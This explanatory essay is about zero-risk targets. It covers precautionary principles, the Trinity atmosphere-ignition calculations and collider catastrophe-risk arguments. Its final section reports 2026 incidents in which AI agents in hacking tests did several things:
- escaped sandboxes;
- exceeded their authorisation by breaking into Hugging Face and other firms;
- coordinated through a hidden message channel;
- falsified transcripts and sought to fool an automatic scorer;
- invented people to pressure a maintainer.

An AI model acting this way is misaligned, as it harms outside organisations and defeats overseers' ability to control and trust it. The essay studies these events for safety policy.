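A precautionary principle implies a zero target only if it combines a very low standard of evidence with a remedy that allows no remaining risk. Manson's catastrophe principle has both features, and nobody can follow it, because every alternative might also end in catastrophe. The Wingspread statement also implies a zero target if it requires an activity's proponent to prove absolute safety. If the proponent only has to show that the risk is below a stated limit, the statement works much like airliner certification.

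The Rio Declaration does not imply a zero-risk target, because it calls only for cost-effective measures. EU law does not allow zero risk as the test and requires officials to set a risk threshold, though they may leave it unstated. Trade law lets a country choose zero risk as its target once it has evidence of a real risk. The Delaney Clause works similarly, since it applies only after tests have shown that an additive causes cancer.

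Even the rule in Peterson's proof, which puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of everything else, does not require reducing the chance of catastrophe to zero. Under this rule, people choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe but ignore negligible chances, so they always need a de minimis level, below which a chance counts as negligible. That level is hardest to set for harms that nobody could recover from, such as human extinction, which some people fear AI could cause.

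A rule that bans any activity with a plausible route to catastrophe comes closer to a zero-incident target in practice, but the harm may continue after the activity stops. Two years after Denmark stopped using virginiamycin in feed, a third of the bacteria sampled from its broilers were still resistant to the drug.

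## The first atomic bomb test and particle colliders: risks to everyone at once

After every accident described so far, people were still alive to change the design or the rules. Physicists have twice had to consider an accident that might have left nobody alive. They asked whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and later whether a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Nobody would accept even one such accident, but people still had to decide how small the chance must be, and they could not learn that from past failures.

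### Could the air catch fire?

At a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set off a nuclear reaction in the air. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if that released enough heat to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Compton later recalled that they decided to seek more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Hans Bethe, who would lead the theorists at Los Alamos, did the first calculations and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he later said in an interview (Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

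Los Alamos tested the bomb, under the code name Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The best-known version of the safety argument is in a secret 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it, because the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy, but hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.

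The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming, for example, that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment Horgan published, thinks the three found this ratio uncomfortably low.

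But no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. By the report's figures, doing so would have required the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, and the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. So the estimate of 1.6 could have been badly wrong without endangering the atmosphere.

Later work increased the estimated margin of safety. Before the Trinity test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built an accelerator to find out, and Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In the 1970s, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb at least 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

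### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but it was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all would mean about 7,000 deaths on average. The "Compton constant", a proposed estimate of the chance of losing control of a very advanced AI, is named after this story.

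Bethe rejected Compton's figure, writing in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When the Cambridge physicist Kent asked him about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

Kent adds that the 1946 report gives no probability and no data from which to calculate one. It mentions a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he probably did say what it attributes to him. If so, the calculated risk was made up, though Compton may have been sincere about the limit.

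Compton and Oppenheimer kept working on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Stopping in 1942 therefore carried its own grave risk. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, although the war with Japan continued.

### Has nature already run the experiment?

Colliders drive particles into each other at close to the speed of light. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) when a letter writer in *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in his reply but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might produce strangelets. He did not think a disaster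 plausible.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four separate conditions that would all have to hold for this to happen, and most physicists find the theoretical arguments against them convincing.

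The reviewers also made an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so already.

*Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) compares natural cosmic-ray collisions with those at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. Over four billion years, the Earth has undergone about 6 × 10^22 collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's, about 600,000 times the 10^17 that the LHC produces in ten years. Since the Earth has survived, the rule of three puts the chance of disaster from ten years of LHC collisions at no more than about one in 200,000. The Sun has survived about 7 × 10^26 such collisions, which lowers the limit to about one in 2.4 billion.

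These limits apply only if the natural collisions are comparable to those in a collider. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products keep moving fast, so a tiny black hole might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so some products could move slowly enough for the Earth to capture them.

In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues tried to solve this problem for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would be slow enough for a newly forming star to absorb, and they would later destroy the star. Dar and colleagues used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the chance of disaster at RHIC below 2 in 100 million over ten years. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) described ways in which such limits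 could fail if strangelets had unexpected properties.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another weakness. Nobody lives on a destroyed planet, so all observers will find that their planet has survived, however common such disasters are. They corrected for this by using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that their upper limit on the risk from accelerators was one in a trillion a year. The LHC has run without a disaster since it started in 2008, but this is poor evidence of safety because nobody would have survived to observe one.

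In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. First, according to several physical theories, the black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably carry an electric charge. The Earth would already have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, so its survival would be evidence that they are harmless. Third, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged black holes. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed these stars, yet astronomers can see very old ones.

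### An expected 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their limit of 2 in 100 million "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population of the time:

2/100,000,000 × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths

He argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same. The leader of CERN's safety panel called multiplying the probability by the number of deaths "absurd". But regulators make similar calculations for nuclear plants, and many demand more caution when an accident could kill many people at once.

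Some of the original reassurances were mistaken. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result, which limited the risk of disaster to 2 in a billion a year, made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. A risk at that limit would mean one expected disaster over that period, or a 63% chance of at least one. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a one-in-10,000 limit left "a comfortable margin of error", although this would allow 600,000 expected deaths. The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

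The 120 deaths are an upper limit, not an estimate. The true risk could be zero, and Kent accepts that it is zero if current physics is right. He objected only to the claim that the cosmic-ray limit was reassuring enough by itself.

To find a low enough limit, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which are meant to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. If the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing six billion people is about one in 10^15 a year. He then included the people who would never be born. If ten billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, each for 100 years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives, which lowers the limit to about one in 10^22 a year.

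Enough collisions may have happened in nature to show that the LHC meets even limits this strict. By the rule of three, showing that its annual risk is below one in 10^15 would take about 3 × 10^31 past collisions without a disaster. About 42,000 stars like the Sun would supply them. The limit of one in 10^22 would take about 420 billion such stars, and astronomers can detect the light of far more than that. The cosmic-ray argument therefore depends more on whether natural collisions are a sound comparison for the LHC's than on how many there have been.

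Kent's critics objected that he ignored the benefits of physics, which might one day save many lives. He replied that benefits can justify taking a risk but can't make it negligible. Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. Kent put the asteroid risk at roughly one in a billion a year, so the test would allow up to about six expected deaths a year. He saw no reason why an unavoidable natural risk should excuse an avoidable one, just as a factory owner may not kill a few neighbors early because they will all die eventually.

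### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated risk of one in a billion assumes that the calculation is right. Ord and colleagues separate the two questions. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. The overall risk is about 1,000 times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

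An error rate of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The strangelet analysis by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

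High stakes do not prevent mistakes either. In 1954, Los Alamos physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

A published probability of disaster becomes almost meaningless when it is small enough. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once mentioned a probability below one in 10^40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. To believe that figure, a person would have to be almost as sure that no hidden error in the physics could conceal a disaster.

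The same reasoning applies to Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible. His argument makes P(X if A) zero, but P(X) is still above zero if there is any chance that he was wrong and the air could burn.

The weak point in this reasoning is P(X if not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In the table, the published risk is always one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is always one in 1,000.

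| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

For example, RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument it relied on, but correcting the flaw still left a very low upper limit on the risk. A strangelet disaster would require several unlikely conditions even if the cosmic-ray argument were worthless, so the top row of the table may be too pessimistic.

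Ord and colleagues nevertheless concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the report had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without an argument for it. If society would accept only one expected death, the figure would have to be below 1.5 in a million.

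A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk from error. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the first row of the table, this would cut the overall risk from one in a million to about 2 in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's three lines of defence work this way. But Kent warned that theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments share assumptions, so one mistake could invalidate both, much as one tsunami flooded several generators at Fukushima. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) notes, for example, that its comparison with cosmic rays assumes special relativity.

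### Comparing worst cases

If nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, one option is to ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. It is absurd as a general rule, because anyone who followed it would refuse to cross a road to collect a large prize.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited version of maximin as the core of the precautionary principle, drawing on conditions that John Rawls had set out. His version applies only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes from the alternatives. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, to exclude far-fetched fears.

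Delaying a collider fits these conditions fairly well, at least for people who are not physicists. The wartime bomb project does not, because its leaders cared a great deal about beating Germany. Compton's reported views were inconsistent. He told Buck that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which is maximin reasoning, but maximin would also rule out the three-in-a-million odds he reportedly accepted.

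Critics can object that Gardiner's rule still depends on probabilities. Calling a threat realistic means judging that its probability is not negligible, so the rule needs a de minimis level, as the rule in Peterson's proof does. Probabilities are also rarely either known or wholly unknown. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to respond to warnings of disaster, observes that most risk decisions rely on imprecise and disputed expert estimates, and argues that there is no alternative to using them. Sunstein's objection applies too, because the rule gives no answer when every option could end in extinction.

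### Repeated exposure to ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) treat such disasters as "ruin" problems, in which a whole system could fail. They would forbid an action suspected of risking severe, widespread harm unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe.

The case for treating ruin differently is that any fixed yearly risk above zero makes ruin certain in the end, just as a gambler who keeps betting everything he owns will eventually lose it all, however good the odds. If humanity takes a chance p of ruin each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a clean record. With p at one in 1,000, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis of one year's risk can miss this, because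 each year's gamble may look worthwhile by itself.

The mathematics is correct, but "in the end" can be a very long time away. At Kent's limit of one in 10^15 a year, the total risk over the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable is only one in a million. The risk also need not stay fixed. If the chance of ruin were 1% this decade and halved every decade after that, humanity would have a 98% chance of never being ruined. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to live indefinitely with a substantial risk, but a much weaker reason to reject a single small one. Trinity was a single test, but small risks taken one after another add up, as they do across many nuclear reactors.

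Avoiding every new risk would still leave some chance of ruin, such as from an asteroid strike. Suppose a new technology carried a one-time extinction risk of one in a billion but eliminated an asteroid risk of one in a billion per year. After one year, it would have prevented as much risk as it created, and after that it would reduce the total risk. A rule against any chance of ruin would forbid the technology and so leave humanity in more danger.

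Taleb and colleagues ask for near-certainty, not complete certainty, and they apply their rule only to particular kinds of harm so that it does not forbid everything. Much then depends on how much certainty the rule requires. If we were 99.9% sure that an action wouldn't kill everyone, the expected death toll would still be about 8 million at today's population. If Ord and colleagues are right about hidden errors, no scientific argument may be able to show that the risk is as low as one in 10^15.

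Anyone who takes tiny probabilities seriously must also explain why those probabilities don't rule out harmless acts. Ord and colleagues consider dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that when there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out in the collider case, because there was a proposed, though speculative, mechanism by which strangelets could destroy the Earth, and no comparable mechanism for switching a collider off.

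The objection is weaker when the claimed probability is large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes this point about AI, where people who warn of disaster usually claim probabilities that are "very far from tiny". A 1% chance of human extinction would mean about 80 million expected deaths, so someone who believed that estimate could object to the risk without using maximin or the ruin argument.

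## AI agents in 2026: what zero incidents would require

AI developers already have accidents to study, whereas physicists had to assess the risk of destroying the planet without a past case. By early October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The known harm is to data and computer systems, not to people.

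### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sealed test environment, or sandbox, to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

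Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI had provided for installing tools. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, helped with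 the investigation.

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and combined them with weaknesses in the company's own systems. In its report, OpenAI describes agents searching for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes in its own report that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject a flag calculated that way. As far as METR knows, the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

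Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and copied four private collections of code. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in under 13 hours. They also put some private data in public places. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen credentials.

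The stolen data and credentials were actual harm, and the agents also caused two near misses. One agent changed a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but the change never reached a product. Inside OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted file with one they controlled, though OpenAI found no evidence that any computer ran it.

### Two months of warnings

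OpenAI had many chances to prevent the break-in. On 8 May an agent in training, stuck on a task that needed files from the internet, tried and failed to get out through the package store. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an OpenAI team had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the package store to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

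The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, fixed the flaw they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several of these warnings and failed to act on others.

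Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert, and told the public a day later.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models broke into a total of three real organisations. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

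Four of the six runs hit the same company because its website shared a name with the fictional target. The model, Opus 4.7, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It kept attacking after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public library removed it about an hour later. A newer test model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. That may be a sign of improvement, but three cases under different conditions are too few to show it.

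Anthropic describes these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). The open connection supports that description, but Opus 4.7's behaviour counts against it.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet through a configuration error and hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model had also changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May (Willison, 2026).

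The same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, so the three failures were not independent. A better check of Irregular's set-up might have prevented most of them.

### How many incidents were there?

The widest definition of an incident includes any case where an agent exceeds its authorisation. By that definition, the four developers had at least eight: one break-in at Hugging Face, three incidents by Claude, one by Muse Spark and three by Gemini. Fewer incidents meet the legal definitions because those were written mainly for disasters.

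The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They must make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, with a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify, although it is unclear how far the rules cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

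California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for what counts as an incident. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

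One part of the Californian definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether this covers the Hugging Face case depends on disputed details. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, on a small scale, to make it look as if they had run different commands. OpenAI replied in its own report that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs its graders and monitors use, and that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, with little sign that they were trying to fool people.

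New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, too late to cover any of these events. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators have since brought the act closer to California's law, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

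The table applies each definition to three cases. One is a test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents targeted real people and organisations, but investigators found no resulting harm. The entries are plausible readings of the definitions, not official rulings.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Claude's three break-ins | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeded its authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
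| OECD: actual harm | Yes | Yes | Mostly hazards |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | Arguable | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably not | Probably not |
| New York's act as passed in 2025 | Probably | Arguable | Arguable |

A company whose target is zero critical safety incidents, as California's law defines them, could therefore argue that it met the target in the year its agents attacked Hugging Face.

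The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. AISI's test could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 separate actions. The Hugging Face attack was one event carried out by 700 agents. An OECD monitor that uses AI to classify news reports logged Meta's case twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage but still classifies the event as an incident. METR has compiled 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

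None of these counts includes incidents that nobody has noticed. Claude's earliest break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Until late July, Anthropic had recorded zero such incidents, and a reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have changed that.

### Ten runs in 122

AISI's test gives an unusually clear incident rate because the institute also published the number of clean runs. It ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer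 refused.

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. If runs are independent, the chance that 50 of them are all clean is

(112/122)^50 ≈ 1.4%

The average doesn't show the large differences between models. AISI traced two of the 19 actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs must have been of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Chance that 50 runs are clean |
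|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | Less than 0.001% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 23% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | Between 3% and 100% |

The last row uses the exact version of the rule of three. Zero incidents in 44 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.6%, so the other five models may or may not be safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so one bad run made others more likely. The chance of 50 clean runs could therefore be well above 1.4%, but a set with one bad run could have many.

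This rate does not carry over to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. The rate depends heavily on such conditions. Anthropic's review found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. Part of the gap again comes from definitions, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and AISI counted failed attempts.

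Nobody has published a comparable rate for agents in everyday use, but OpenAI has measured part of the difference between testing and everyday use. In preliminary experiments, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computers outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. As an illustration, if AISI's rate also fell by a factor of 100, fifty runs would have a 96% chance of producing no incidents, but a million runs would still produce about 820. A 95% chance of no incidents in a million runs would require a further reduction by a factor of about 16,000.

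Zero is a far more realistic target for hacking tests than for deployed agents, because developers run fewer tests and can disconnect the test computers from the internet. Without a connection, the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and AISI could not have happened as they did. OpenAI would have needed stronger isolation, because its agents found their own way out, but its staff had weeks of warning. These incidents were probably avoidable, even if some accidents with AI are inevitable. Disconnected tests would be less realistic, and AISI allowed internet access partly because real attackers have it. Its new policy requires a specific justification for each connection.

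### Learning from accidents

Altman argues that some accidents are tolerable because the industry can learn from each one, as aviation does. He later clarified that he considered a plane crash much worse than the Hugging Face attack. He meant that the industry might never have a large accident if it learns quickly from small ones, Financial Express reported.

Some learning of this kind took place in July. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and found break-ins that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But OpenAI had learned too little from the escapes of May and June. The nuclear industry had the same problem before Three Mile Island, when a warning from an earlier near miss did not reach the operators who needed it.

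Critics object that learning by accident fails if one of the accidents can't be undone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The News International. An AI system that escaped human control for good, or helped someone start a deadly pandemic, would leave few chances to apply the lessons. The strength of this objection depends on what share of accidents become irreversible. If the share were one in 1,000, 100 accidents would carry about a 10% chance of at least one irreversible one. If it were one in a million, the chance would be 0.01%. Nobody knows the share, and it could rise as models become more capable.

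People may also learn the wrong lessons from small accidents. BP's record of minor injuries gave no warning of the Texas City explosion because the injuries and the explosion had different causes. Stronger sandboxes would help prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but they would not prevent harm from an AI system that people had deliberately connected to a power grid.

Altman seems to accept part of this objection. When Fortune asked him about a 10% chance of human extinction, he said he had no idea how anyone could estimate that, but that companies must act so that they are "not taking any of those numbers of risk". Together, his remarks suggest that he would tolerate small accidents but almost no risk of extinction.

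His comparison with aviation also leaves out much of what makes flying safe. Airlines learn from crashes, but manufacturers must first persuade a regulator that no single failure will cause one. Accident investigators have legal powers and do not need the airline's invitation. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI by invitation, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR stands by its findings and says the report notes any important redactions, but it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with access to the models and their training data.

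### Why zero may be harder for AI

A clean safety record goes out of date quickly when the technology keeps changing. An airliner's design may stay in service for decades, long enough for its record to become informative, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

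Copies of a model also share its flaws, as copies of any program do. But agents can pass on what they find, so one agent's failure can show others how to fail, which doesn't happen among the components of a nuclear plant. One agent at OpenAI discovered 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. On 19 July, after the attack was over, agents running a different model found digital keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of the package store.

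The greatest difference between agents and mechanical components such as valves is that agents pursue goals. An agent with a difficult task may keep searching until it finds a combination of weaknesses that gets it past every barrier. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Training had made the problem worse by rewarding models that reached correct answers through forbidden routes. The system was complex and tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms, and it also contained agents that were searching for its weak points.

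People can also use AI agents to attack on purpose. OpenAI expects criminals, who will have no reason to keep safeguards on, to copy the methods its agents used. When Hugging Face first announced the intrusion, it knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model powered them or who was responsible. A zero target that covers deliberate misuse therefore depends on people the developer doesn't control, much as a target of zero deaths involving a Waymo depends on other drivers.

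### What makes it easier

AI developers have better records than most accident investigators. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' written reasoning and actions. Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct the attack in hours from more than 17,000 logged events, which it says would normally take days. After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, investigators had no record of what the pilots were thinking.

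Records help only if someone reads them in time. The traces of Claude's first break-ins sat in Anthropic's files for three months. METR had so much text to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI says the automatic monitor it now uses on models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that assessment already knowing what to look for. Staff also did receive an alert on 27 June, and they let the test continue.

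Developers can also repeat an AI accident safely. OpenAI could rebuild the test, alter the instructions and measure how often its models still tried to break out, whereas Boeing could not crash the same aircraft repeatedly to find out which change would have saved it. However, a model may behave differently once a test resembles a famous incident, and testers can repeat only the accidents they already know about.

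A developer can also recall a model quickly if it holds the only copies. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, three days after linking its agents to the attack. Six days later it found and shut down one more version. Models with public weights cannot be recalled, since anyone may keep a copy, but they also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used one for its analysis because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish its investigators from attackers and blocked the investigators' requests. A rule of zero harmful answers would cause more legitimate requests to be blocked.

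### Zero for the gravest events

One way to reconcile the two positions is to set different targets for different events. Vision Zero already does this by aiming at deaths and serious injuries and tolerating minor crashes. For AI agents, a tiered target might look like this:

| Kind of event | Example | Target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | An agent shuts down a power grid, or a model spreads copies of itself beyond anyone's control | None | Stop the system and keep it off until outside experts have found the cause |
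| Serious | An agent breaks into another organisation and takes data | Fewer each year, all reported | Independent investigation |
| Near miss | An agent escapes from a sandbox, or its attack fails | All reported | Shared quickly with other developers |

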